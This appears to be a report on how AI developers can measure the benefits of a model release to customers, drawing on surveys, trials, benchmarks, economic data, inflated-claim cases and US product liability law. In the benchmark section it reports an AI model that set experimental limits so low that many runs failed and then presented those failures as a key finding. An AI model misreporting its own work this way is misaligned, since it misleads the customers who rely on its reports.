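People who keep using a product presumably find it worth their time, but a count of users doesn't measure how much they gain. Counts of work done have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and equal quality is a large assumption.

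Developers choose which customers give testimonials, but testimonials can still indicate what kind of gain to look for. Anthropic published several rounds of them with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found the later ones "more substantial", though he thought an AI had written them. He warmly recommends the model for long or difficult tasks, but for most purposes he doesn't expect it to be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, which customers already had. Customers who praise the new model may therefore have been nearly as happy with the old one.

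Surveys at least include people whom the developer didn't pick. METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that it had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, and METR suspects this was because they had in mind its earlier findings about misjudged productivity. METR also looked at some respondents' public work and found signs that the highest estimates were too high.

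### Estimates from conversation logs

A developer can also study what people do with its model. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. Claude estimated that the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI reduced the time by about 80%. Anthropic then extrapolated from these figures to the productivity of the whole US workforce.

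Conversation logs cover a wider range of work than any trial, but they leave out what the user does after the conversation ends. If AI shortens a 90-minute task to 18 minutes and the user then spends half an hour checking and correcting the result, the saving falls from 72 minutes to 42. The logs also don't show whether the user ever used the answer, and the estimates come from the product whose value is in question.

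In January 2026, Anthropic corrected one omission in its productivity estimate by accounting for how often Claude succeeded. This cut the estimate by about half, according to The Decoder, a news site. Through Anthropic's programming interface, Claude succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that would take a person under an hour and about 45% of those that would take over five hours. In the chat app, its success rate fell much more slowly as tasks got longer because users could correct it as they went, though their corrections also take time.

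A large saving on a task can be a small saving on a job. METR (2026), which has applied Anthropic's method to transcripts of coding agents, expresses the result as a ratio:

*time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI*

Cutting the time a task takes by 80% makes it five times faster. But if a nurse uses AI for tasks that fill a tenth of the working week, saving 80% of that time frees only 8% of the week. A developer can estimate the 80% figure from the logs, but needs to know about the rest of the nurse's job to estimate the 8%.

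### What people would accept to give AI up

Time isn't the only thing that people get from AI, and much of the use is free. Economists therefore try to measure consumer surplus, the value that users get beyond what they pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, the economists estimated an average value of $124.50 a month, and then calculated:

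*$124.50 × 115 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year*

The measured gain already excludes the fee, because someone who gives up a paid tool also stops paying for it. For comparison, one estimate puts worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025 at $14.2 billion.

The median user would have accepted only about $11. A minority with very high valuations accounts for most of the total. Of all users, 12% turned down $500, and if they value AI at exactly that much, they contribute $60 of the $124.50. The true figure for these users could be far higher, because the economists capped it at $500. It could also be lower, because the offers were hypothetical, and some people refuse such offers but would accept real money.

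Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the 2024 consumer surplus at $97 billion, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The latest estimate is $183 billion. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the results, all of the growth between March and July 2026 came from new users, and the average user's valuation fell slightly.

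These surveys are good evidence that many people would miss AI, but poor evidence of how much any one release benefits them, because they compare having AI tools with having none, and most users could switch to a rival. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and people who used several tools did not value them more. They take this as a possible sign that the tools are close substitutes. They also left out harm to third parties, so the $172 billion is not a net benefit to society.

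### Randomised trials

The main problem with comparing AI users and non-users is that keen or able people are more likely to adopt AI. Trials that assign AI at random remove this problem. In one such trial, in the summer of 2024, Google had 96 of its engineers work on a complex programming task. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that those with AI features were about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. They cautioned that the result might not apply to other tools or later dates.

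Starting in August 2025, METR tried to update its trial with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In METR's follow-up (2026), the original programmers were 18% faster with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower).

METR does not trust these numbers, because people who gained most from AI avoided the experiment. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. It considers the results a likely lower bound on the true gain and only very weak evidence of its size.

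Trials are becoming harder to run as the benefits grow. One solution is to give everyone AI but vary the model. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training program. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

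This design suits release decisions better than a comparison with working without AI, because it measures the improvement over a model that customers already have. The developer could fairly claim that programmers would do this sort of task much faster with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6. It would also have to compare Fable 5 with the best rival available at the time before claiming that the release caused such a gain. The design also covers only one task with an easily measured goal, which is a narrow sample of what customers do.

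### Benchmark scores and usable work

Developers often use benchmarks to show how useful a new model is. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at roughly 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These results compare the two models fairly, but they don't measure how much of the work customers need is finished.

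Epoch AI tested the difference in October 2026 by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff graded the results as they would an employee's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, consider this a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

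Some of the mistakes were not obvious. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A customer who accepted the report would have been worse off than with no report.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmarks. A model could therefore lead the index and still produce work that a customer would have to correct before using.

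The test is small, and it disadvantages AI in two ways. The models worked alone, whereas a customer would normally correct them and could still save time overall. Epoch also excluded a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, so the average omits one of AI's successes.

On a larger set of freelance projects, the share that AI can complete to a paying client's standard is rising quickly. The best agent completed 2.5% when the Remote Labor Index began, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But Brand and Burnham (2026) consider the projects in this and similar tests too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession (*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

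### Earnings and output

If AI saves people a lot of time, the effect should eventually appear in pay, hours or output. In the most careful attempt to find this effect, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect, such as accountancy, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records and compared how adopters and similar non-adopters fared before and after ChatGPT appeared.

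They found no effect on average earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2% two years after the launch. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains. Adopters did move into new occupations more often. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few people moved to raise the average.

The workers' reports may still be right. If an accountant finishes a report an hour early and starts on another one, recorded hours stay the same, and the employer or its clients may get all the benefit. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check this because their data on firms' revenue ended in 2022. Their earnings records end in December 2024, before today's agents existed. The study doesn't support a developer's claim that users earn more, or a critic's claim that models released in 2026 have no value.

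National statistics are more recent but harder to interpret. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that a US productivity take-off had begun (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Officials had revised job growth down by about 403,000 while the economy grew strongly, which implies more output per worker. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas came to think in March that the newest figures showed signs of gains from AI.

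The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that the US productivity data are noisy and that the growth could come from spending on AI infrastructure rather than from the use of AI. It adds that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. According to geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, his colleague Daniel Rock thinks the AI in the current statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up. Whichever explanation is right, national figures can't isolate the effect of one company's model, let alone one release.

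### Biases that inflate gains and biases that hide them

Besides self-report and the choice of enthusiastic customers, three problems tend to make gains look too large.

An hour saved may not produce an hour's worth of extra output. In a Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users spent saved time on other tasks and fewer than 10% took more breaks, so most of the time was not idle. But its value depends on what the other tasks were. Valuing the hour at the worker's wage assumes that the extra work is as useful as the average hour's work.

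AI can also create extra work for people who aren't surveyed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes records from 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individuals were still producing more, but review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. The net effect could still be positive, since review may have started as a small part of the work. A survey of the people who wrote the code would miss the added reviewing, bugs and incidents entirely. Similarly, 10% of Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with their students' use of it.

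Averages can also hide people who lose. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. Whether AI caused this is disputed. Humlum and Vestergaard see a similar decline in Denmark, but firms that adopted chatbots did not drive it, and Brookings, a research institute in Washington, judged in a review that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. If AI is responsible, it displaced young people whom customers would otherwise have hired, and customer surveys miss that loss. Averages can hide large gains too. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed METR's follow-up and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall but 25% for the programmer who gained most.

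Studies can also understate customers' gains, mainly by missing the value of work that nobody did before. Suppose a hospital starts translating its discharge instructions into every patient's language. A study of time saved would record no gain, or even a loss, because the task used to take no time. Counting what human translators would have charged would overstate the gain. If they would have cost $200 per patient and the hospital never thought that worth paying, the translation is worth between nothing and $200 to the hospital, though perhaps more to the patient. Epoch AI similarly points out that without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different, so the time they would have needed to write AI-written code by hand is an upper bound on the time saved.

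Some of the new work that comes with AI is not a gain. In Danish workplaces that promoted chatbots, roughly one user in six had taken on entirely new tasks. Across the whole survey, about 35% of the new AI-related tasks consisted of reviewing AI's output or making sure that people used it properly, which is extra work that using AI creates.

These errors don't reliably cancel out. Testimonials and conversation logs probably overstate gains, and recent trials of programmers probably understate them, so a developer that can choose its evidence can overstate or understate the gains.

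### How developers test for harm

Dangerous abilities are measured more carefully than customers' gains. For example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that METR runs to find out whether AI could speed up its own development. The tests compare models with skilled people on difficult tasks. For biological risk, researchers have gone further and run a full trial with human participants.

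*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

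Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Newer models might give a different result.

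The trial tested growing cells and copying DNA, which are also ordinary skills for a student or a vaccine researcher, so it is evidence about benefits as well as harms. A developer can't fairly cite it to show that its model hardly helps novice attackers while claiming that the model greatly helps novice scientists. Because the range of possible effects includes AI making success 2.62 times as likely, anyone worried about misuse should consider that possibility, but anyone claiming a benefit should admit that the effect could also be zero or negative.

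Developers have some reason to test harms more thoroughly than benefits. They need to discover a catastrophic ability before release, whereas customers can try a product and stop paying if it disappoints them. But customers try the model after the developer has decided to release it, too late for their experience to inform that decision, and a renewal shows only that the model is worth its price to that customer. Google's experiment with its own engineers shows that a developer can run a randomised trial of benefits. Anthropic, by contrast, supported the claims about customers' benefits in its risk reports mostly with user counts.

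## When have claims of customer benefit been inflated?

Companies and researchers have repeatedly claimed benefits that their evidence did not support. In AI, the best-documented examples come from advertising and research on new materials. There is no well-known case of a developer releasing a dangerous model because of a benefit claim that later proved false. Such a case would be hard to recognise, though, because developers publish few benefit figures that anyone could check later.

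Inflated claims can be honest. Some sellers advertised results they had not measured, but other inflated claims came from scientists who overstated a real achievement or analysts who chose a baseline that made the benefit look larger.

### Microsoft's claims for Copilot

Microsoft sells businesses an AI assistant called Copilot as a paid addition to Word, Excel and its other office programs. On its website, Microsoft told potential buyers that 67% of users reported being more productive within 6 weeks, 70% within 10 weeks and 75% after longer use. The National Advertising Division (2025), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, reviewed the evidence.

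The figures came from a survey of 885 business users, who rated their agreement with statements about Copilot's benefits on a five-point scale. The Division concluded that the survey measured how productive people felt rather than how productive they were. It added that users knew Copilot was supposed to make them productive, which could have influenced their answers. Microsoft had written only that users "say" they are more productive, but the Division found that the exact percentages and time periods still made the claim sound objective. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

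The rise from 67% to 75% may also be misleading. The survey grouped people by how long they had used Copilot, and those who found it useless may have given up before the tenth week.

Nobody can calculate how inflated the claim was, because the survey did not measure productivity. Copilot may well have helped most of these people. But the programmers in METR's trial felt 20% faster when they were 19% slower, so people can believe a tool sped them up even when it slowed them down.

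During the inquiry, Microsoft told the Division that it had permanently withdrawn five other claims in the ordinary course of business. They included "Completing everyday tasks 29% faster" and a projected return on investment of 112% to 457% over three years. The Division did not judge these claims, so they have not been shown to be exaggerated. It found support for Microsoft's main claims about summarising and drafting, but objected to the suggestion that Copilot works "seamlessly" across programs. One version, Business Chat, could produce only text, which users had to copy into Word or PowerPoint. Microsoft disagreed with the conclusions about its phrasing but said it would follow the recommendations.

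### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken action against sellers whose evidence was weaker than Microsoft's. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 in a settlement that became final in early 2025.

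Another company, Workado, advertised that its tool could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general writing, barely better than chance. According to the FTC, Workado had trained the tool to work well only on academic writing.

*The Ad Standard* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simpson Thacher, reports that in 2026 the FTC also challenged sellers of "AI-powered" marketing services, alleging that the services did not use AI. If the allegation is right, customers got no benefit from AI, even if the services worked well.

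These claims all helped to sell products, not to justify a severe risk to the public. An unhappy DoNotPay subscriber could cancel and complain to the FTC, but if a developer cites inflated benefits to justify risking an epidemic, the people exposed to that risk can't escape it by cancelling a subscription.

### A study that MIT disowned

In late 2024 an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published what looked like some of the best evidence yet that AI speeds up science. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large US company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 of its scientists in random order. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovation.

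Two of MIT's leading economists praised the study. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress both cited it. These citations made it part of the evidence available to policymakers, but there is no sign that any developer used it to defend a release.

MIT began a confidential review in February 2025 after hearing concerns about the paper's data. That May, it announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and noted that the author was no longer at MIT. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, asked people not to rely on its findings and were concerned that it was already affecting projections of what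 AI would do for science.

MIT did not publish the outcome of its review, citing student privacy, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong. There is also no corrected figure to compare with the 44%. The study is no longer evidence of how much similar tools help scientists, which may be a lot or hardly at all.

A developer that cited the study in January 2025 could have done so in good faith. Random assignment normally makes a study more convincing than a survey of satisfied customers, but it can't make up for unreliable data. Readers could not check the data with the company because the paper did not name it.

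### Are predicted crystals discoveries?

Google DeepMind's claim about new crystals is still disputed, though both sides accept that the underlying method has value. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced in November 2023 that DeepMind's AI tool GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, and described 380,000 of them as stable enough to be promising candidates for laboratories to make. The paper said GNoME had "multiplied the number of technologically viable materials known to humanity" and mentioned batteries, solar panels and superconductors.

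DeepMind made these claims when it presented the tool and published the 380,000 predictions free of charge, not to defend a dangerous release. But hundreds of thousands of new materials would be the kind of benefit to cite if a developer wanted to show that a powerful model was worth some risk.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined part of the list. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), they reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once, and raised three main objections.

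First, the entries were predictions. Chemists usually call a compound a material only when someone has shown a use for it, and DeepMind had not done that for any compound on the list.

Second, some of the compounds would be impractical. More than 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in minute quantities. About 23,500 more contain other highly radioactive elements, such as plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list.

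Third, many of the crystals were probably variants of known ones. GNoME's predictions rely on calculations that effectively assume a temperature of absolute zero, where each kind of atom can occupy its own place in the crystal. At the temperatures at which chemists make crystals, similar atoms usually mix at random, so one known, disordered crystal can appear in the predictions as many new, ordered ones. One entry, for example, puts terbium and samarium atoms in separate places, but the two elements are so alike that a chemist would almost certainly get a mixture with a known structure.

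Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and found a known crystal with a matching or closely related structure for every one. The sample is small, so even if a quarter of the list had truly new structures, there would be about a 6% chance of picking none of them. But the result would be unlikely if most of the list were strikingly new.

Later work supports the third objection. Nature reported in 2025 that Johannes Margraf, a computational chemist at the University of Bayreuth, and his colleagues had trained a model on crystals that people had made. It predicted that 80% to 84% of DeepMind's stable compounds would be disordered in reality. Song, Law and Cheng (2026), in *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis*, traced the unusual number of low-symmetry crystals in DeepMind's list to the same artificial ordering. *Navigating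 Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports that a manual inspection linked many of DeepMind's candidates to plausible disordered crystals already on record.

DeepMind said it stood by "all claims" in its paper, Silicon Republic reported. A spokesperson told Nature that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of the predicted compounds, and that GNoME's structures had helped guide the creation of several new caesium compounds. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author who has since left DeepMind, accepted that many of the structures predicted to be ordered would probably turn out to be disordered. He said the tool was mainly meant to point researchers towards compounds worth investigating.

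DeepMind found 736 of the compounds by searching the scientific literature after it had made its predictions, so they are better evidence of GNoME's accuracy than of its benefit. If other teams made them without GNoME's help, they are not part of its net additional benefit. There are fewer caesium compounds, but they are stronger evidence of benefit because GNoME helped chemists make them. It would be unfair to treat the other 379,000 or so compounds that GNoME predicted to be stable as failures, since chemists have tried to make very few of them.

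Laboratory tests of similar predictions have had mixed results. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted compounds from three public databases by melting the ingredients together. Most did not form as predicted. Four gave previously unreported ordered structures, and three of those were new compounds. Another method might have produced some of the others. An earlier team made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a single, well-understood chemical family, while a third team made none of 15 in less familiar systems. The share of predictions that leads to something new therefore seems to depend heavily on which ones a laboratory tries.

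Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. DeepMind's announcement cited A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Critics re-examined the data and concluded that none were new. In a correction, A-Lab's researchers revised the count to 36 of 57 and explained that "new" meant new to their prediction system. Unlike Di Gianluca and colleagues, they count partly disordered versions of a target as successes. A-Lab's co-leader, Gerbrand Ceder, told Nature that this is the usual standard for comparing predictions with experiments.

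### Insecticide on soybean seeds

Pesticide makers have to defend their benefit claims to a regulator, so disagreements over those claims are on record in unusual detail. Neonicotinoids are insecticides that suppliers often apply to seeds before planting. Environmental groups and some scientists worried about harm to bees, and US pesticide law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits. Farmers used treated seed on about 30% of American soybean land and paid around $7.50 per acre for the treatment, or roughly $175 million a year.

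*Benefits of Neonicotinoid Seed Treatments to Soybean Production*, an EPA analysis (Myers and Hill, 2014), found that the treatments gave farmers little benefit in most situations. For two major pests, only 5 of 60 published comparisons showed that the treatment significantly protected the harvest compared with doing nothing. About 65% of growers named no target insect. Compared with the next-best method, usually a spray, the treatment was worth $0 to $6 per acre, or at most $52 million a year nationally.

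The EPA received more than 40,000 comments. Myers, Mallampalli and Wyatt (2017) reviewed about 150 substantive ones, including responses from six companies, in *Biological and Economic Analysis Division (BEAD) Response to Public Comments*. Bayer claimed a profit of about $18.50 per acre. AgInfomatics, a consulting group the manufacturers had paid, produced three estimates. The figures differ largely because they measure different things.

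| Source | What the estimate compares treated seed with | Gain per acre |
|---|---|---|
| Bayer | Untreated seed | $18.50 |
| AgInfomatics | Untreated seed | $8.26 |
| AgInfomatics, from a survey of farmers | Next-best alternative, including saved time and peace of mind | $11.93 |
| AgInfomatics | Switching to sprays | $3.30 |
| EPA, 2014 | Next-best alternative | $0 to $6 |
| EPA, 2017, parts of the mid-South with many soil pests | Next-best alternative on the market | $23 |
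| EPA, 2017, Midwestern farms where beetles spread a virus | Spraying | $5, rarely $17 |

When AgInfomatics compared treated seed with spraying, its result was well within the EPA's range. Bayer's figure was more than five times as high. It may still be roughly right for a farmer who would otherwise do nothing in a field with many pests. But it would be misleading as an estimate of what farmers in general would lose without the product, because some would spray instead and others have no pests to control.

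Some of the industry's other arguments were weaker. Loveland Products reported that insecticides raised yields by an average of 87% in internal trials that the EPA had not seen, whereas AgInfomatics had found an average of 2.8%. Loveland may have meant that 87% of its trials showed some increase, since DuPont reported gains in about 80% of its own trials. The EPA also thought AgInfomatics had counted one benefit twice by adding the harvest that insects would destroy on untreated land to the cost of the sprays that would prevent that loss.

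Several companies argued that farmers would not pay for a product that didn't work. The EPA agreed that wide use can be a sign of benefit, but some farmers had little choice. Of 20 experts who answered a question about untreated seed, 9 said it was difficult or impossible to obtain. Suppliers often packaged the insecticide with fungicides or with the seed variety the farmer wanted. AI customers can be in a similar position when a software supplier adds a model to a product they already use.

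The EPA had made mistakes of its own. It had relied on national averages, which hid the larger gains in the mid-South, and had assumed that farmers could always mix an insecticide into a spray they were already applying, when many would have to drive over the field again. After correcting both mistakes, it raised its national estimate to as much as $215 million a year, four times its earlier maximum but only about 0.6% of the value of the soybean crop. The EPA maintained that benefits were generally low outside the two regions it had reassessed.

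### Overstated costs of restriction

When a company warns that a restriction would cost its customers $1 billion, it is also claiming that they would gain $1 billion from avoiding it. If the restriction would actually cost them $400 million, the company has overstated the benefit of release by $600 million. Studies of past regulations can therefore help show how far to trust forecasts of what a delay or safeguard would cost.

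*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 regulations, mostly American. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 and too low for only 3. This seems to confirm the suspicion that people exaggerate the cost of rules before they take effect.

However, forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were often accurate for rules from the EPA and the US workplace safety agency, and the errors were about as likely to be too low as too high. Total costs were lower than forecast largely because the rules achieved less than expected, partly through incomplete compliance, so their benefits had probably been overestimated too. The clearest exaggeration was for rules that used economic incentives, where unit costs were consistently lower than forecast. Unexpected innovation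 seems to have been an important reason.

The soybean case shows how such innovation can make a restriction cheaper. The EPA based its figure of $23 per acre for the mid-South on the assumption that seed treated with permethrin, an older insecticide, would stay off the market. Permethrin was already legal for this use and worked about as well as neonicotinoids against soil pests, but suppliers sold little seed treated with it, possibly because neonicotinoids were so common. If a restriction led suppliers to sell permethrin-treated seed widely, the EPA expected farmers' losses to be negligible.

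AI customers could adapt to a delay too, in which case they would lose less from it than the developer forecast. But the study of regulations also suggests that those who favour a delay may overestimate how much risk it would remove.

### When caution withheld a benefit

Governments can also be too slow to accept a benefit. In 1991 a large trial by Britain's Medical Research Council showed that folic acid, a vitamin, prevents most cases of spina bifida and similar birth defects if women at high risk take it before and during early pregnancy. The United States required manufacturers to add it to many grain products from 1998. Britain did not decide to add it to flour until 2021, partly because officials were concerned that it could hide the signs of vitamin B12 deficiency in older people.

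*Prevention of Neural Tube Defects in the UK* (Morris et al., 2016) estimated that if Britain had followed the American policy, about 2,000 fewer pregnancies would have been affected by these defects between 1998 and 2012. The concern about older people had some merit, but Britain's caution did a lot of harm.

The evidence for folic acid was much better than the evidence for most benefits AI developers claim. A randomised trial had established the main effect before the decision, and another country's experience soon confirmed that adding folic acid to food worked. A regulator that dismissed every benefit claim as advertising would have made the same mistake as Britain.

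### How claims become inflated

Four errors recur in these cases, and each needs a different correction.

One way to inflate a claim of benefit is to report potential as a realised gain. DeepMind called its predicted crystals discoveries before anyone had made most of them, let alone put them in a battery. A developer could correct for this by multiplying the possible gain by the share it expects to reach users. If one in a thousand predicted materials proves useful, 380,000 predictions are worth about 380 useful materials, minus the cost of identifying them.

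Another way to inflate a benefit is to report users' impressions of their performance as if they were measurements of it, as Microsoft did. Users' impressions are a legitimate reason to investigate a benefit, and for some products, such as entertainment, they may be most of the benefit. But to support a claim about speed or output, someone has to time the work or count the results.

Sellers also report gross gains as net ones. Bayer subtracted the price of its product from farmers' gains, but not what they could have gained by spraying instead. An AI developer makes the same mistake when it ignores what customers could gain from rivals' models.

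Finally, sellers present the customers who benefit most as typical. Workado's detector may have worked well on academic essays, but its customers wanted to check other kinds of writing too. In DuPont's soybean trials, the average gain was 2.7 bushels per acre where insects were numerous and 1.6 under average conditions, so a seller who quoted only the first figure would overstate the usual gain by about 70%. The EPA made the reverse mistake when it relied on a national average that didn't show the larger gains of the farmers who benefited most. Reporting the results and number of customers for each kind of customer would correct both mistakes.

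These errors compound when one claim contains several of them. If each of the four doubled the apparent gain, the claimed gain would be sixteen times the real one.

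## What credit does product liability law give for benefits to users?

When an injured person sues over a product's design in the United States, the manufacturer usually gets credit only for the usefulness that a safer design would have sacrificed. Helping millions of people is no defence for a chatbot's developer if the chatbot would have helped them just as well with a safeguard that the developer left out. A product's total usefulness matters in a few kinds of case, mainly those about prescription drugs and products with hardly any use.

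Some lawyers think AI developers should have to pay for all the harm their models cause, even if the design was reasonable. Under that rule, courts would not have to decide whether a developer's claims about benefits are true.

### The risk-utility test

Some products are dangerous because of a manufacturing error, such as a missing part. Design cases are harder, because the company made the product as it intended. In 1973 the American law professor John Wade proposed seven factors for deciding whether a design is defective. Pollock (1983) lists them in *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp*, an opinion for New Jersey's Supreme Court. The right-hand column applies them to a chatbot that gave a teenager dangerous advice.

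| Wade's factor | Applied to the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Usefulness to the user and to the public as a whole | What do people gain from it? |
| Likelihood and seriousness of injury | How often does it give such advice, and what happens next? |
| Availability of a safer substitute | Do rival chatbots do the same work with fewer dangerous answers? |
| The manufacturer's ability to remove the danger without spoiling the product or making it too expensive | Could a filter catch this advice and leave ordinary conversations alone? |
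| The user's ability to avoid the danger by taking care | Would a careful teenager have spotted the bad advice? |
| The user's likely awareness of the danger | Did the developer give a clear warning? |
| The manufacturer's ability to spread the loss through prices or insurance | Could the developer insure itself and charge subscribers slightly more? |

In practice, the first factor seldom lets a developer weigh all its users' gains against one person's injury, though it seems to allow this. New Jersey Courts' *5.40D-3 Design Defect* (1999), a set of model jury instructions, tells judges to include only the factors that a case calls for, and notes that most claims depend on whether a reasonable safer design existed.

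California's leading case concerned a high-lift loader, which is similar to a large forklift. In 1970 Ray Barker was using one on a steep building site when his load of lumber began to tip. He jumped off, and a falling piece hit him. He argued that the loader should have had outriggers, arms that extend to the ground to steady a machine. A jury found for the manufacturer, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had misstated the law.

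In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.*, Tobriner (1978) set out two ways for a plaintiff to win. The plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and then wins unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Tobriner put this burden on the manufacturer because manufacturers have most of the technical knowledge, such as what another design would have cost.

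In California, a developer that defends a design by citing its benefits has to produce evidence of them, and it loses on that point if the evidence is poor. In New Jersey, by contrast, the plaintiff has to prove that the design was defective.

### The usefulness that a safer design would cost

Many American courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Institute approved it in May 1997 (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, *Restatement Third, Torts*, 1997). Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Henderson and Twerski, the two law professors who drafted the Restatement, argue in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* that most American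 courts already required plaintiffs to show such an alternative in most design cases.

This requirement changes what the jury compares. The New Jersey instructions ask whether the safety benefits of the plaintiff's proposed design are greater than its costs and disadvantages, including "any diminished usefulness or diminished safety". As a formula, the plaintiff needs to show that

*harm the change would prevent > cost of the change + usefulness lost + new harm the change would cause.*

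The loader's ability to lift 5,000 pounds 32 feet counts on neither side of the comparison, because it could do that with outriggers too. The manufacturer's experts addressed the factors that do count, testifying that outriggers were unnecessary for the loader's intended work and that seat belts would have made it harder for a driver to escape in an emergency.

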